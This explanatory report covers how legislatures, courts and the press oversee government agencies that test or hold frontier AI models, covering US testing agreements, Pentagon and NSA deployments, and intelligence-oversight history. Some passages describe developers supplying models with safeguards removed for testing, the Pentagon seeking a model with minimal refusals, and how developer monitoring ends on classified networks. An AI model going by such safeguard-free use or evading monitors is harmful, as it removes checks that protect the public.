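# Parliamentary and press oversight of government agencies that evaluate or hold frontier AI models

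## Which government bodies test or hold frontier AI, and who is meant to check them?

Several governments now test the most capable AI systems before the public can use them, and some intelligence, defence and nuclear agencies run such systems on secret networks. Legislatures and the press have tried for decades to check secret agencies by controlling their money, limiting their powers in law and exposing what they did, with mixed results. How well those controls can work on frontier AI depends on the kind of agency and exactly what it holds.

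A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluating a model means testing what it can do and how it behaves, usually through access that the developer grants. Holding a model means having lasting use of it inside government, through a contract, a copy on a government network or possession of its weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model without its developer. American policy also has a narrower label, "covered frontier models". Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models fit that label, using a classified benchmark that tests for dangerous cyber capabilities.

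### Degrees of possession

An agency can have a model in five ways, which differ in how much the agency can do without the developer's knowledge.

| Degree | What the agency has | What it can do without the developer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary test access | A loan of the model, often before release | Keep its findings to itself and, on a classified test system, its questions too |
| Hosted service under contract | Lasting use of a model that the developer runs | Act on the answers as it likes |
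| Copy on a classified network | A model on machines the developer cannot reach | Ask anything, as often as it likes |
| Possession of the weights | The model itself, in a form the agency can copy and alter | Retrain the model, strip out its refusals, install it elsewhere |
| State-trained model | A model with no outside developer | Hide that the model exists |

Most government testing in the United States depends on developers lending their models. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISSI since autumn 2026), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so all five big American developers now voluntarily give the centre early access. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations,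 some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre. Testers need such versions because they learn little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon if it refuses to answer. But this means the models lent to the centre can be more dangerous than the versions sold to the public.

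How much a developer can see of a test depends on where the test runs. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can in principle log every question. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where the developer may see far less. CAISI has also partnered with the nonprofit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating a system while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods could let a government test a company's model without showing the company the test questions.

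Developers can best see how an agency uses their model when they host it themselves. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes such a contract with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The model runs only in the cloud. OpenAI operates the safety software around it, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and keeps security-cleared engineers and researchers involved. It can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. OpenAI also said that the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement.

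On paper, the company can notice misuse, judge it and withdraw the service. That is a lot of control for a supplier to keep, but there are three reasons to discount it. The description comes from the company itself. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", with listed exceptions that rely heavily on existing law and policy. The employees best placed to spot a breach hold security clearances that restrict what they can tell anyone else.

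Most of this control disappears once a copy of the model is on a classified network. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic later told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). An Associated Press report in Newsday adds that the company said it cannot manipulate Claude inside classified military networks. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since it was fighting a claim that it might sabotage its customer. But by August 2026 the Pentagon had retreated from the idea that the company kept a back door, on which it had based its risk assessment.

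According to the same filing, the Pentagon can test models before it deploys them. This testing protects the Pentagon as a customer, but it doesn't show outsiders how the Pentagon uses the models afterwards. The developer, often the only outsider with the technical knowledge to recognise misuse, can no longer monitor that use.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has something between a network copy and full possession of OpenAI's o3 model. The laboratory announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3 on a classified network, for work that includes research on the ageing of plutonium (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The weights were delivered physically, and Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a report for Vox, described an OpenAI representative arriving with armed security and locked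 metal briefcases. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reproduces the passage. The laboratory's announcement leaves out the terms that determine whether the laboratory may alter the weights or move them to another machine.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an agency can download them and hold the full model. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements include one with Nvidia, whose open Nemotron models the user can inspect and modify, as TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explained. Chinese developers publish weights too, and NIST lists a CAISI evaluation of one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. An American agency can therefore inspect and modify a Chinese model more freely than most of the leading American ones. Open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, but Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*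 put the top open models less than a year behind.

None of these arrangements involves a model that the state trained itself. The closest is a model that a company adapts for one customer. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier company to supply custom models to national security customers. Outsiders who study the public version of Claude therefore can't assume that those customers use the same model.

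### Three kinds of body

Civilian testers evaluate models but mostly do not hold them. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and has no permanent legal standing; by November 2026 it also had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI also lacks regulatory powers, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Unlike either institute, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is backed by a statute, the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

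Intelligence and defence agencies use frontier AI models. The NSA, which collects electronic intelligence for the United States, reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos model in offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers on site (Financial Times, cited in The Decoder, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*). In May 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies to put their systems on its classified networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). Google's agreement reportedly covers "any lawful government purpose" (The Information, cited in Telegraph India, *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*).

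Energy laboratories have their own supercomputers, which the testers and many of the users lack. Los Alamos shares the Venado supercomputer with two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a part of the Department of Energy. A private contractor manages Los Alamos for the government, so a legislator's question about the model there may have to pass through the department, the agency and the contractor.

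The kind of body determines who may question it and what they may be told. In Washington, legislation on CAISI goes through the House Science Committee. The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA, mostly in closed session, and the armed services committees also authorise the nuclear weapons programme. Three different appropriations subcommittees fund CAISI, the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories, and none of these committees covers the whole subject.

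Secrecy rules also vary by agency. Anyone can file a freedom-of-information request for CAISI's unclassified records, though exemptions protect what companies submit in confidence. The NSA can refuse most requests on national security grounds. At the laboratories, the Atomic Energy Act makes much information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it is created. In Britain, AISI's parent department is subject to the Freedom of Information Act and answers to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is not covered by the act and answers to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material.

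The bodies do not keep to these boundaries. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the American centre to lead "unclassified evaluations" and to work with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies on evaluation. In Britain, the intelligence services have had access to Mythos through AISI, according to an Axios report cited in The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Transformer also reported that AISI took a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as its interim director. If intelligence agencies get access to a model through a civilian tester, the committee that oversees the tester may not have clearance to ask what those agencies do with it.

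### What it takes to hold an agency to account

Scholars of public administration commonly break accountability into three steps: the agency must disclose what it did, someone outside the agency must judge it, and a consequence must follow if the judgement goes against the agency. All three are needed. A committee that hears everything but can change nothing cannot correct the agency, while a legislature with the power to cut a budget needs to know what the money buys to decide whether a cut is justified.

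The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon produced real but narrow accountability. The two sides argued in public, and a federal judge examined the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the judge blocked it in August 2026, with an appeal expected and a second case still open. The court ruled on how the Pentagon had treated a supplier, not on how the military had used Claude on its classified networks. The case began only because a company with money and lawyers had been injured. A person whom an agency had wrongly singled out using the same model would probably never find out.

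Money, law and the press each serve these steps differently. Control of money helps mainly with the third, since a legislature can refuse to pay. It also helps with the first, because an agency that wants funds has to explain what they are for, at least to the committees that vote on them. The public has little financial information to start from. When Noury reported the seven classified-network deals, the Pentagon had not immediately answered a question about their financial terms.

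A statute can require an agency to report, set the standard by which others judge it, and attach a penalty, or it can leave any of these out. The June 2026 executive order sets up secret benchmarking and early government access to models, but it does not require that the results be reported to Congress.

The press contributes to oversight mostly through disclosure. Journalists cannot compel an agency to change or cut its budget, but they can embarrass people who can. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) revealed that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A companion article, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), drew on records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue to get the records, and it obtained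 them only because an older law, the Freedom of Information Act, gave it the right to request them and to enforce that request in court.

### What secrecy protects and what it can hide

There are serious reasons to keep some of this secret. A hostile state could learn from a published benchmark which capabilities worry the testers, and any developer could use it to train a model to pass. A detailed account of how evaluators got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. If a tester finds that a model can break into a widely used piece of software, publishing that before anyone has fixed the flaw would help attackers first. Companies also have reasons to want secrecy, and when testing is voluntary, a developer that expects a government to leak its trade secrets can stop lending its models. The June 2026 order therefore makes government access subject to protections for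 confidentiality and intellectual property.

Secrecy also hides mistakes. If a classified test is badly designed, few people can notice, and a model may be released or withheld because of a wrong result. Secrecy can hide abuse too. ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, argued in a court brief that the Pentagon and other agencies already gather vast amounts of sensitive data, that AI tools make this data far more revealing, and that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from the result. The groups were advocating limits of the kind Anthropic wanted, and their brief is more an argument about danger than proof of misconduct. But secrecy would keep outsiders from obtaining such proof even if misconduct had occurred.

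In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the administration working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". The measures may have been sound, but legislators without access to them could not tell.

Much of this conflict is over details that would help an adversary, such as the questions in a benchmark or the steps of an attack. An adversary gains much less from knowing how many models an agency tested, under what legal authority or at what total cost, and a legislature can use those facts. Democracies have usually shared the sensitive details only with a small group of cleared legislators, so everyone else must rely on that group to do its job well.

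## How do legislators learn what secret agencies do?

Cleared legislators depend on a secret agency for most of what they know about it. Until the mid-1970s, American legislators asked such agencies little. Subcommittees of the armed services committees nominally watched the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), but Congress mostly trusted the agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. Congress lost that trust when the press reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home and a Senate inquiry followed in 1975. The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977.

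### What American agencies must tell Congress

The main rule, a federal law in the U.S. Code, requires the president to keep Congress's two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. The president must also promptly report illegal activity and any steps to correct it. But the committees have no veto, so an agency that has told them about a planned activity can go ahead even if they object.

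The director of national intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies, and the heads of those agencies have a similar duty. Under U.S. Code section 3092, they must hand over any material that either committee requests for its work, including the legal basis for an activity, but only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. An agency can cite that phrase to withhold material. The committees can reply that, under section 3091, nobody may use the intelligence oversight law to treat a disclosure to them as unauthorised. The two sides usually bargain over what the committee will see.

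An agency is also the first to judge what counts as "significant". If the NSA starts using a new AI model to sort intercepted messages, its managers could call this a significant new activity or a routine software upgrade. A report on a significant activity must be in writing and explain why the activity matters, but the director of national intelligence sets the standards for such reports.

A stricter rule applies to controlled access programmes, secret programmes that only an approved list of people may know about. An agency's head must notify the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the party leaders in Congress before starting one. The director of national intelligence must then brief them on every such programme at least twice a year. If an agency put a frontier model in such a programme, these briefings would probably be the legislators' best chance of hearing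 about it.

Separate rules govern covert action, which means attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Under U.S. Code section 3093, the president must first make a written finding that the action is necessary, naming every agency that will take a significant part. The president must normally report the finding to both committees before the action begins. In an emergency, the president can decide first and write the finding within 48 hours.

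In extraordinary circumstances, the president can also limit notice of a covert action to eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this exception, known as the "Gang of Eight", to a law of 1980. Since Congress tightened the exception in 2010, the president must give written reasons for the restriction, tell the other committee members that a notice exists, and describe it in general terms. After 180 days, the president must either show the notice to all committee members or restate the reasons for restricting it, and can keep restating them indefinitely.

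A short notice to a few busy leaders may give them little information. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reported that observers described some past notices as oral and often cursory, with only the committees' senior members and one or two aides present. A leader who hears about a complicated operation this way can object to the president in private, but has few people to ask whether the objection is sound.

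Most government use of frontier AI would fall outside the covert action rules, because the definition of covert action excludes intelligence collection and traditional military activities. An agency that uses a model to analyse intercepts therefore has only the general duty to inform. When a model does support a covert action, the president's finding must disclose any plans to use outside third parties. Contractors are exempt, so the finding need not mention the company that built the model.

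Committee members do most of their work behind closed doors, through hearings, briefings, letters and legally required reports. CNAS's *Intelligence Oversight Priorities for the 116th Congress* (2019) pointed out that even other members of Congress may have little idea how well the committees do this work. According to E-International Relations, members can read key documents only in specified places, must leave their notes behind, and face limits on what they may discuss with colleagues, staff or outside experts. Often only the government presents its case. James Sensenbrenner, a Republican who helped write the law behind a large surveillance programme and later became sceptical of it, called such briefings "rope-a-dope" sessions.

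This is a serious handicap when the subject is technical. Suppose an agency tells a committee that a model passed a secret safety test. A member who doubts the result can't take the test to a machine learning researcher at a university and ask whether it measures anything useful. The committee can hire specialists with security clearances, but it has to find them and compete with AI companies to hire them.

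When an agency refuses to cooperate, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. Issuing one usually requires the majority party's support. If an official defies the subpoena, the committee can ask its chamber to hold the official in contempt, but enforcement then depends on the Justice Department agreeing to prosecute or on a civil case that may outlast the Congress that brought it. Committees therefore use subpoenas mostly as leverage in negotiations.

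Subpoenas sometimes work well on individual witnesses. In May 2026 a CIA officer, James Erdman, testified under subpoena to the Senate homeland security committee over his agency's objections. He accused the CIA of illegally monitoring the computers and phones of people investigating it, according to *Inside the Langley showdown over JFK and MK-Ultra secrets* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet. The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater". When two House members went to CIA headquarters the next day to ask about disputed files, they had to leave their phones, notepads and aides behind, and they met an archivist instead of the director. The column's account is partisan, but these visiting conditions match complaints members of both parties have made for years.

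### Watchdogs inside the executive branch

Legislators also get information from inspectors general, auditors who work inside an agency but report to Congress as well as to its head. These auditors have a standing right to read internal files and interview staff. At the CIA and many other agencies, the president nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice.

Inspectors general also handle complaints from intelligence employees who want to reach Congress lawfully. Under a 1998 law, an employee can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An engineer who saw an agency misuse an AI model could use this process without leaking. Its weakness is that the complaint passes through the agency it concerns.

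The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews how the US government's counterterrorism work affects privacy and civil liberties. It has five members, at most three from one party. It can see classified files and publish its conclusions, but it can't order an agency to stop a programme. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the board published a detailed account of the NSA's collection of telephone records, which ordinary legislators could read, and concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. The board's mandate would cover an AI system that searches for terrorists, but not one that writes malware or helps to design a nuclear weapon.

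### Britain and Germany

In Britain the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees MI5 (domestic security), MI6 (foreign intelligence) and GCHQ (signals intelligence). It has nine members from the two Houses of Parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then votes on its own members. Ministers cannot sit on the committee, which elects its own chair. In 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling as chair, but Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won with opposition votes. The Conservatives expelled Lewis from their parliamentary group the same day.

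The 2013 act gave the committee the power to require information from the agencies, which it could previously only request. A minister can still withhold sensitive material if disclosing it to the committee would be against the interests of national security, or anything the minister could properly refuse to give an ordinary Commons committee. The committee can examine past operations of significant national interest, but it generally can't look into one that is still under way unless the prime minister asks it to. It must also send its reports to the prime minister before publication, and the prime minister can require cuts to protect the agencies' work.

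These powers have shaped what the committee could find out. In 2018 it reported that British personnel had supplied questions for 232 interrogations by foreign services after they knew or suspected that the detainees were being mistreated. It wanted to question officers involved, but ended the inquiry early because the government had so restricted its access to them. The prime minister can also delay a report. The committee sent Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but an election followed, and the report did not come out until July 2020 because a new committee had to form first.

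The committee's staff belong to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and contains some of the bodies the committee oversees. In May 2025 the committee complained publicly that this arrangement compromised its independence and that its budget had not kept up with the growth of the agencies. It wanted its staff moved out of the Cabinet Office. The dispute matters because the committee's nine members serve part-time alongside other parliamentary work and depend on these staff to notice what an agency has left out.

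In Germany, the executive has less say over who oversees the intelligence services. The Bundestag, the lower house, elects the members of the Parliamentary Control Panel, and each candidate needs a majority of all its members. A parliamentary majority can therefore keep opponents off the panel. In 2025 the Bundestag rejected candidates from both Alternative for Germany, the largest opposition party, and the Left. The federal government must inform the panel about the services' general activities and about events of particular importance. Panel members can inspect files, visit the services' premises and question their staff, and a permanent commissioner investigates on their behalf. The government can refuse information or access on limited grounds, such as protecting its internal decision-making.

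### Why legislators look less than they could

Legislators with access often seem not to use it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) offers the best-known explanation. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, hoping to catch violations and deter others. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect what an agency does, complain and seek a remedy. Legislators then respond when someone complains.

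McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol spends time on decisions that bother nobody and, because it covers only a sample, misses many that do. With an alarm, the people harmed look for the problems, and the legislator gets credit for helping them. A Congress that holds few routine inspections may therefore still control its agencies well. The argument works well for an environmental regulator, for example, because companies and campaigners read its decisions.

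Secrecy disables most of these alarms. People can't complain about surveillance they don't know about, and interest groups can't study decisions they can't read. Those who do know, mainly employees and contractors, risk prosecution if they go public. In other fields, Congress can get information from think tanks and interest groups, as an interview published by Good Authority explained, but this outside help is much weaker for intelligence. Cleared legislators therefore have to patrol more than their colleagues on other committees, even though secrecy makes patrolling harder.

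Amy Zegart and Julie Quinn argue in *Congressional Intelligence Oversight: The Electoral Disconnection* (2010) that intelligence oversight is weak because it earns legislators so little at elections. The work is complicated and time-consuming, members can say almost nothing about it to voters, and it brings few benefits to their districts. Former CIA director Michael Hayden has said that nobody ever got a bridge built by serving on the intelligence committees, a remark repeated in the Good Authority interview.

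Zegart's *Eyes on Spies* found that Congress did far less oversight of intelligence than of other policy areas. Such comparisons are limited, because two hours of hostile questioning in a closed room may do more than ten public hearings. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if legislators had weak incentives to oversee intelligence. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart blames Congress itself, arguing that electoral incentives and turf battles between committees have left it with too little expertise and too little power over intelligence budgets. For example, the House has long limited how many years most members can serve on its intelligence committee, which pushes people off at about the time they have learned the subject.

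*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) complicates this picture a little. It found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. If researchers had been missing informal oversight in general, they could have missed some in intelligence too. But the study covered the whole executive branch, and it is easier to question a farm agency by phone or letter because neither requires a secure channel. Party loyalty is a separate obstacle. Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* found that committees pay less attention to overseeing the executive when their own party holds the White House.

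Some legislators do the work of oversight despite these obstacles. Two episodes from the past two decades are a good test of what the American system can do, because they involved determined senators with high clearances and capable staff.

### Clapper's answer to Wyden

At a public hearing of the Senate intelligence committee on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper said no and, when Wyden pressed him, added "not wittingly". The NSA was in fact collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, showing which number called which, when and for how long.

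Wyden knew that Clapper's answer was false because he had received classified briefings on the programme as a committee member. His office had sent the question to Clapper's office a day in advance and, Wyden said, gave Clapper a chance to correct the answer afterwards. Clapper did not correct it publicly. Neither Wyden nor anyone else on the committee could contradict him without revealing a secret. The public learned that the answer was false three months later, from Snowden's leaks.

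Clapper first said that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could in public. He then wrote to the committee that his answer was "clearly erroneous", and said that he had been thinking of a different programme, which collects the content of communications. His defenders argue that Wyden set a trap by asking a question that Clapper could not answer truthfully in public, but Clapper could have declined to answer or corrected the record after the hearing. He remained director until January 2017, and prosecutors never charged him.

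The committee had received the information that the law required but had no way to use it. Legislators who object to a secret programme can argue in closed session, but if they lose there, they can't appeal to the voters. Wyden has since relied on hints. In February 2026 he published a letter to the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, in which he disclosed that he had sent a classified letter expressing "deep concerns about CIA activities" but did not say what those activities were (Richardson, *February 5, 2026*, 2026).

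### The Senate and the CIA's interrogation files

The Senate committee learned much more about the CIA's interrogation programme, though it took years. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used waterboarding and other brutal methods on some of them. At first the agency told only a handful of congressional leaders. Most members of the committee did not hear about the programme until the day in September 2006 when President George W. Bush announced it publicly.

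In 2007 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate Intelligence Committee looked into it and in March 2009 voted 14 to 1 for a full study of the CIA's detention and interrogation program. The CIA would not send its files to the Senate, so committee staff had to read them in a building the CIA had leased in Virginia, on computers it supplied. The CIA agreed to stay out of the committee's part of the network. Republicans on the committee soon withdrew from the study, after the Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry that made witnesses unlikely to talk.

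The staff reviewed more than six million pages. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, later said that the CIA had quietly removed about 900 documents from the staff's computers in 2010. That year the staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review, which she said agreed with some of their criticisms. The committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages in December 2012. It found that the interrogations had been much harsher than the CIA admitted, that they were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the CIA had misled the White House, the Justice Department and Congress about them. The CIA accepted some criticism of its management but insisted that detainees had provided valuable information. Republican critics objected that the staff had not interviewed the officers involved.

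In January 2014 the CIA searched the committee's side of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the internal review. A CIA lawyer also asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the staff. In March Feinstein accused the agency on the Senate floor of violating the separation of powers. John Brennan, the CIA director, publicly denied that it had hacked the Senate. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's network, and that the criminal complaint against the staff was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department charged nobody on either side, and a review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no punishment for the five employees.

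The committee published a redacted summary of some 500 pages in December 2014, but the full report is still secret. In 2015 Congress restricted interrogators throughout the government to the methods in an Army manual. This is about as much as any committee has achieved against a secret agency, and it depended on a stubborn chair, an inspector general willing to embarrass the CIA, and documents that the CIA had kept. The dispute also shows that if a committee's staff have to test a classified AI system on the agency's machines, the agency may be able to watch them.

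### The checks since 2025

Several of these checks have weakened since Donald Trump returned to office. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including those at the Pentagon and the Energy Department, both of which now have frontier AI on classified networks. In September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by failing to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but she did not reinstate them. Even honest and able successors now know that the president can remove an inspector general without practical penalty.

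In late January 2025, days after he dismissed the inspectors general, Trump fired the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) says that exposure had been the board's only real power and that the firings took it away.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has also been in turmoil. In May 2025 its director, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the head of the National Intelligence Council, the government's senior analysts, after he refused to rethink an assessment that undercut the administration's case about a Venezuelan gang. She also cut her office's staff by about 40%. After she resigned in 2026, Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence background, acting director, and Pulte dismissed at least 21 career staff at the council.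 Trump nominated a prosecutor, Jay Clayton, for the permanent job, then cancelled his Senate hearing hours before it was due to begin, but Clayton had the post by October.

Curlee and Feinberg are former intelligence and FBI officials and fierce critics of the administration, and some of their warnings about what Pulte might do are speculation. But the staff losses are documented, and they affect oversight because the director of national intelligence has to brief legislators on controlled access programmes and set the standards for reports on significant activities. An office with fewer staff will find it harder to do this well, and analysts who fear for their jobs have a reason to leave awkward facts out of what the committees receive.

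Congress did little about it while Republicans controlled both chambers. In January 2026 the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, demanded an immediate briefing from Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard about her presence at an FBI search of a Georgia election office. They invoked her duty to keep Congress fully and currently informed, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Intelligence Committee Democrats Demand Answers on Gabbard Presence*. As members of the minority, they could not compel her to comply. A few months later The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, written by a drafter of the 2004 law that created her office, described Congress as "AWOL". Some Republican senators had complained, but no action had followed.

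When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees that question the agencies, choose the subjects of hearings and have the votes to issue subpoenas, though Trump will still be able to veto their bills. They won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which relied on race calls by the Associated Press. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reported that they took seven Senate seats from the Republicans to reach at least 54, and that early estimates gave them about 255 of the 435 House seats.

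The administration can resist questions from Democrats in Congress. Curlee's essay *After Good Faith*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, noted that the administration had claimed sweeping authority to withhold the information that oversight requires. The Democrats can respond with subpoenas and by attaching conditions to the funding the government needs every year.

Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee, told Reuters that he would investigate the firing of officials whose findings displeased Trump, and whether analysts now censor themselves (*House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies*, The Straits Times, 2026). He said he had seen an official survey from 2025 in which intelligence staff reported "very real political pressure", and that he was trying to declassify similar documents. The Democrats also plan to look at the agencies' ties to contractors,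 which could bring the companies that supply frontier AI before the committee.

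## How does a legislature control secret spending?

A legislature can control a secret agency through its budget because the agency needs new money every year, whereas an official can fight a subpoena for years. The appropriations clause of the US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law" and requires the government to publish a regular account of all public spending "from time to time". Congress has used the first requirement to control secret agencies, but has read the second loosely enough to let them keep their accounts secret.

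Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation act permits the programme and usually caps its cost, and an appropriation act provides the money. Most agencies can spend money that Congress has appropriated but never authorised. Since 1985, however, section 3094 of the U.S. Code has generally let intelligence agencies spend appropriated money on an activity only if Congress "specifically authorized" it. This usually means that the agency named the activity and the amount in a formal budget request, and Congress then authorised and appropriated the money. An intelligence agency also can't use any of its funds for an activity that Congress has refused to fund.

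A committee cannot authorise secret spending by itself. According to the conference report printed in the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1994* (1993), authorisation requires a statute, even if the committees have been told about an activity and agree with it. The report based this on *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision that Congress must pass a law to bind the executive.

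### A secret programme's budget year

Suppose the NSA wants a frontier AI model for cyber operations in fiscal year 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027. The agency describes the project and its price in a classified budget request. The director of national intelligence includes this in a single request for all national intelligence, which the president sends to Congress. The public sees only the total, $81.9 billion, which the director's office published in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The office said it would disclose no other classified figures.

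The intelligence committees question the agency and write the authorisation bill. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its version on 20 July, and its chairman described "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that the bill would significantly increase funding for access to frontier AI models for use in intelligence collection and cyber operations. An outsider could learn little more than this about the NSA's imaginary project, because the sums for individual programmes are in the bill's classified annex.

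The annex contains a schedule of how much each programme may spend. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the schedule has the legal status of public law, so its limits bind the NSA even though the public cannot read them. The annex goes to the president and the appropriations committees, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules. A senator who wants to cut the AI project must therefore first find it in the annex.

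Committees can also attach conditions to the money. The Senate bill would bar the Department of Homeland Security from spending national intelligence money to move its intelligence office into a building it does not own. Congress could use the same kind of condition to bar the NSA from spending money on a particular use of AI. The bill would also require the director of national intelligence to report novel uses of AI to the committees before agencies deploy them.

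Agencies sometimes ignore instructions that have no money attached. Congress's authorisation act for 2025 ordered the director and the defence secretary to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. They didn't set it up, and the intelligence agencies didn't respond to repeated questions about it, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for 2026. The committees then publicly ordered the group again, this time within 30 days.

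The NSA still needs an appropriation. Most intelligence money is hidden inside the annual defence appropriations act, which has its own classified annex. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $1.07 trillion in total, so even a very large AI contract would be a tiny fraction of the bill.

Appropriators can also fund intelligence agencies without the intelligence committees. Congress passed no intelligence authorisation act between December 2004 and October 2010. Each year's defence appropriations act included a sentence deeming its intelligence money "specifically authorized", so the agencies kept spending and the intelligence committees lost much of their influence.

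Congress is often late with appropriations too. It then passes a stopgap law that mostly continues the previous year's spending and usually forbids new programmes. The military operated under such a law for all of fiscal 2025. If that happened in 2027, the NSA might have to wait for its new model, but older programmes would continue without a new review.

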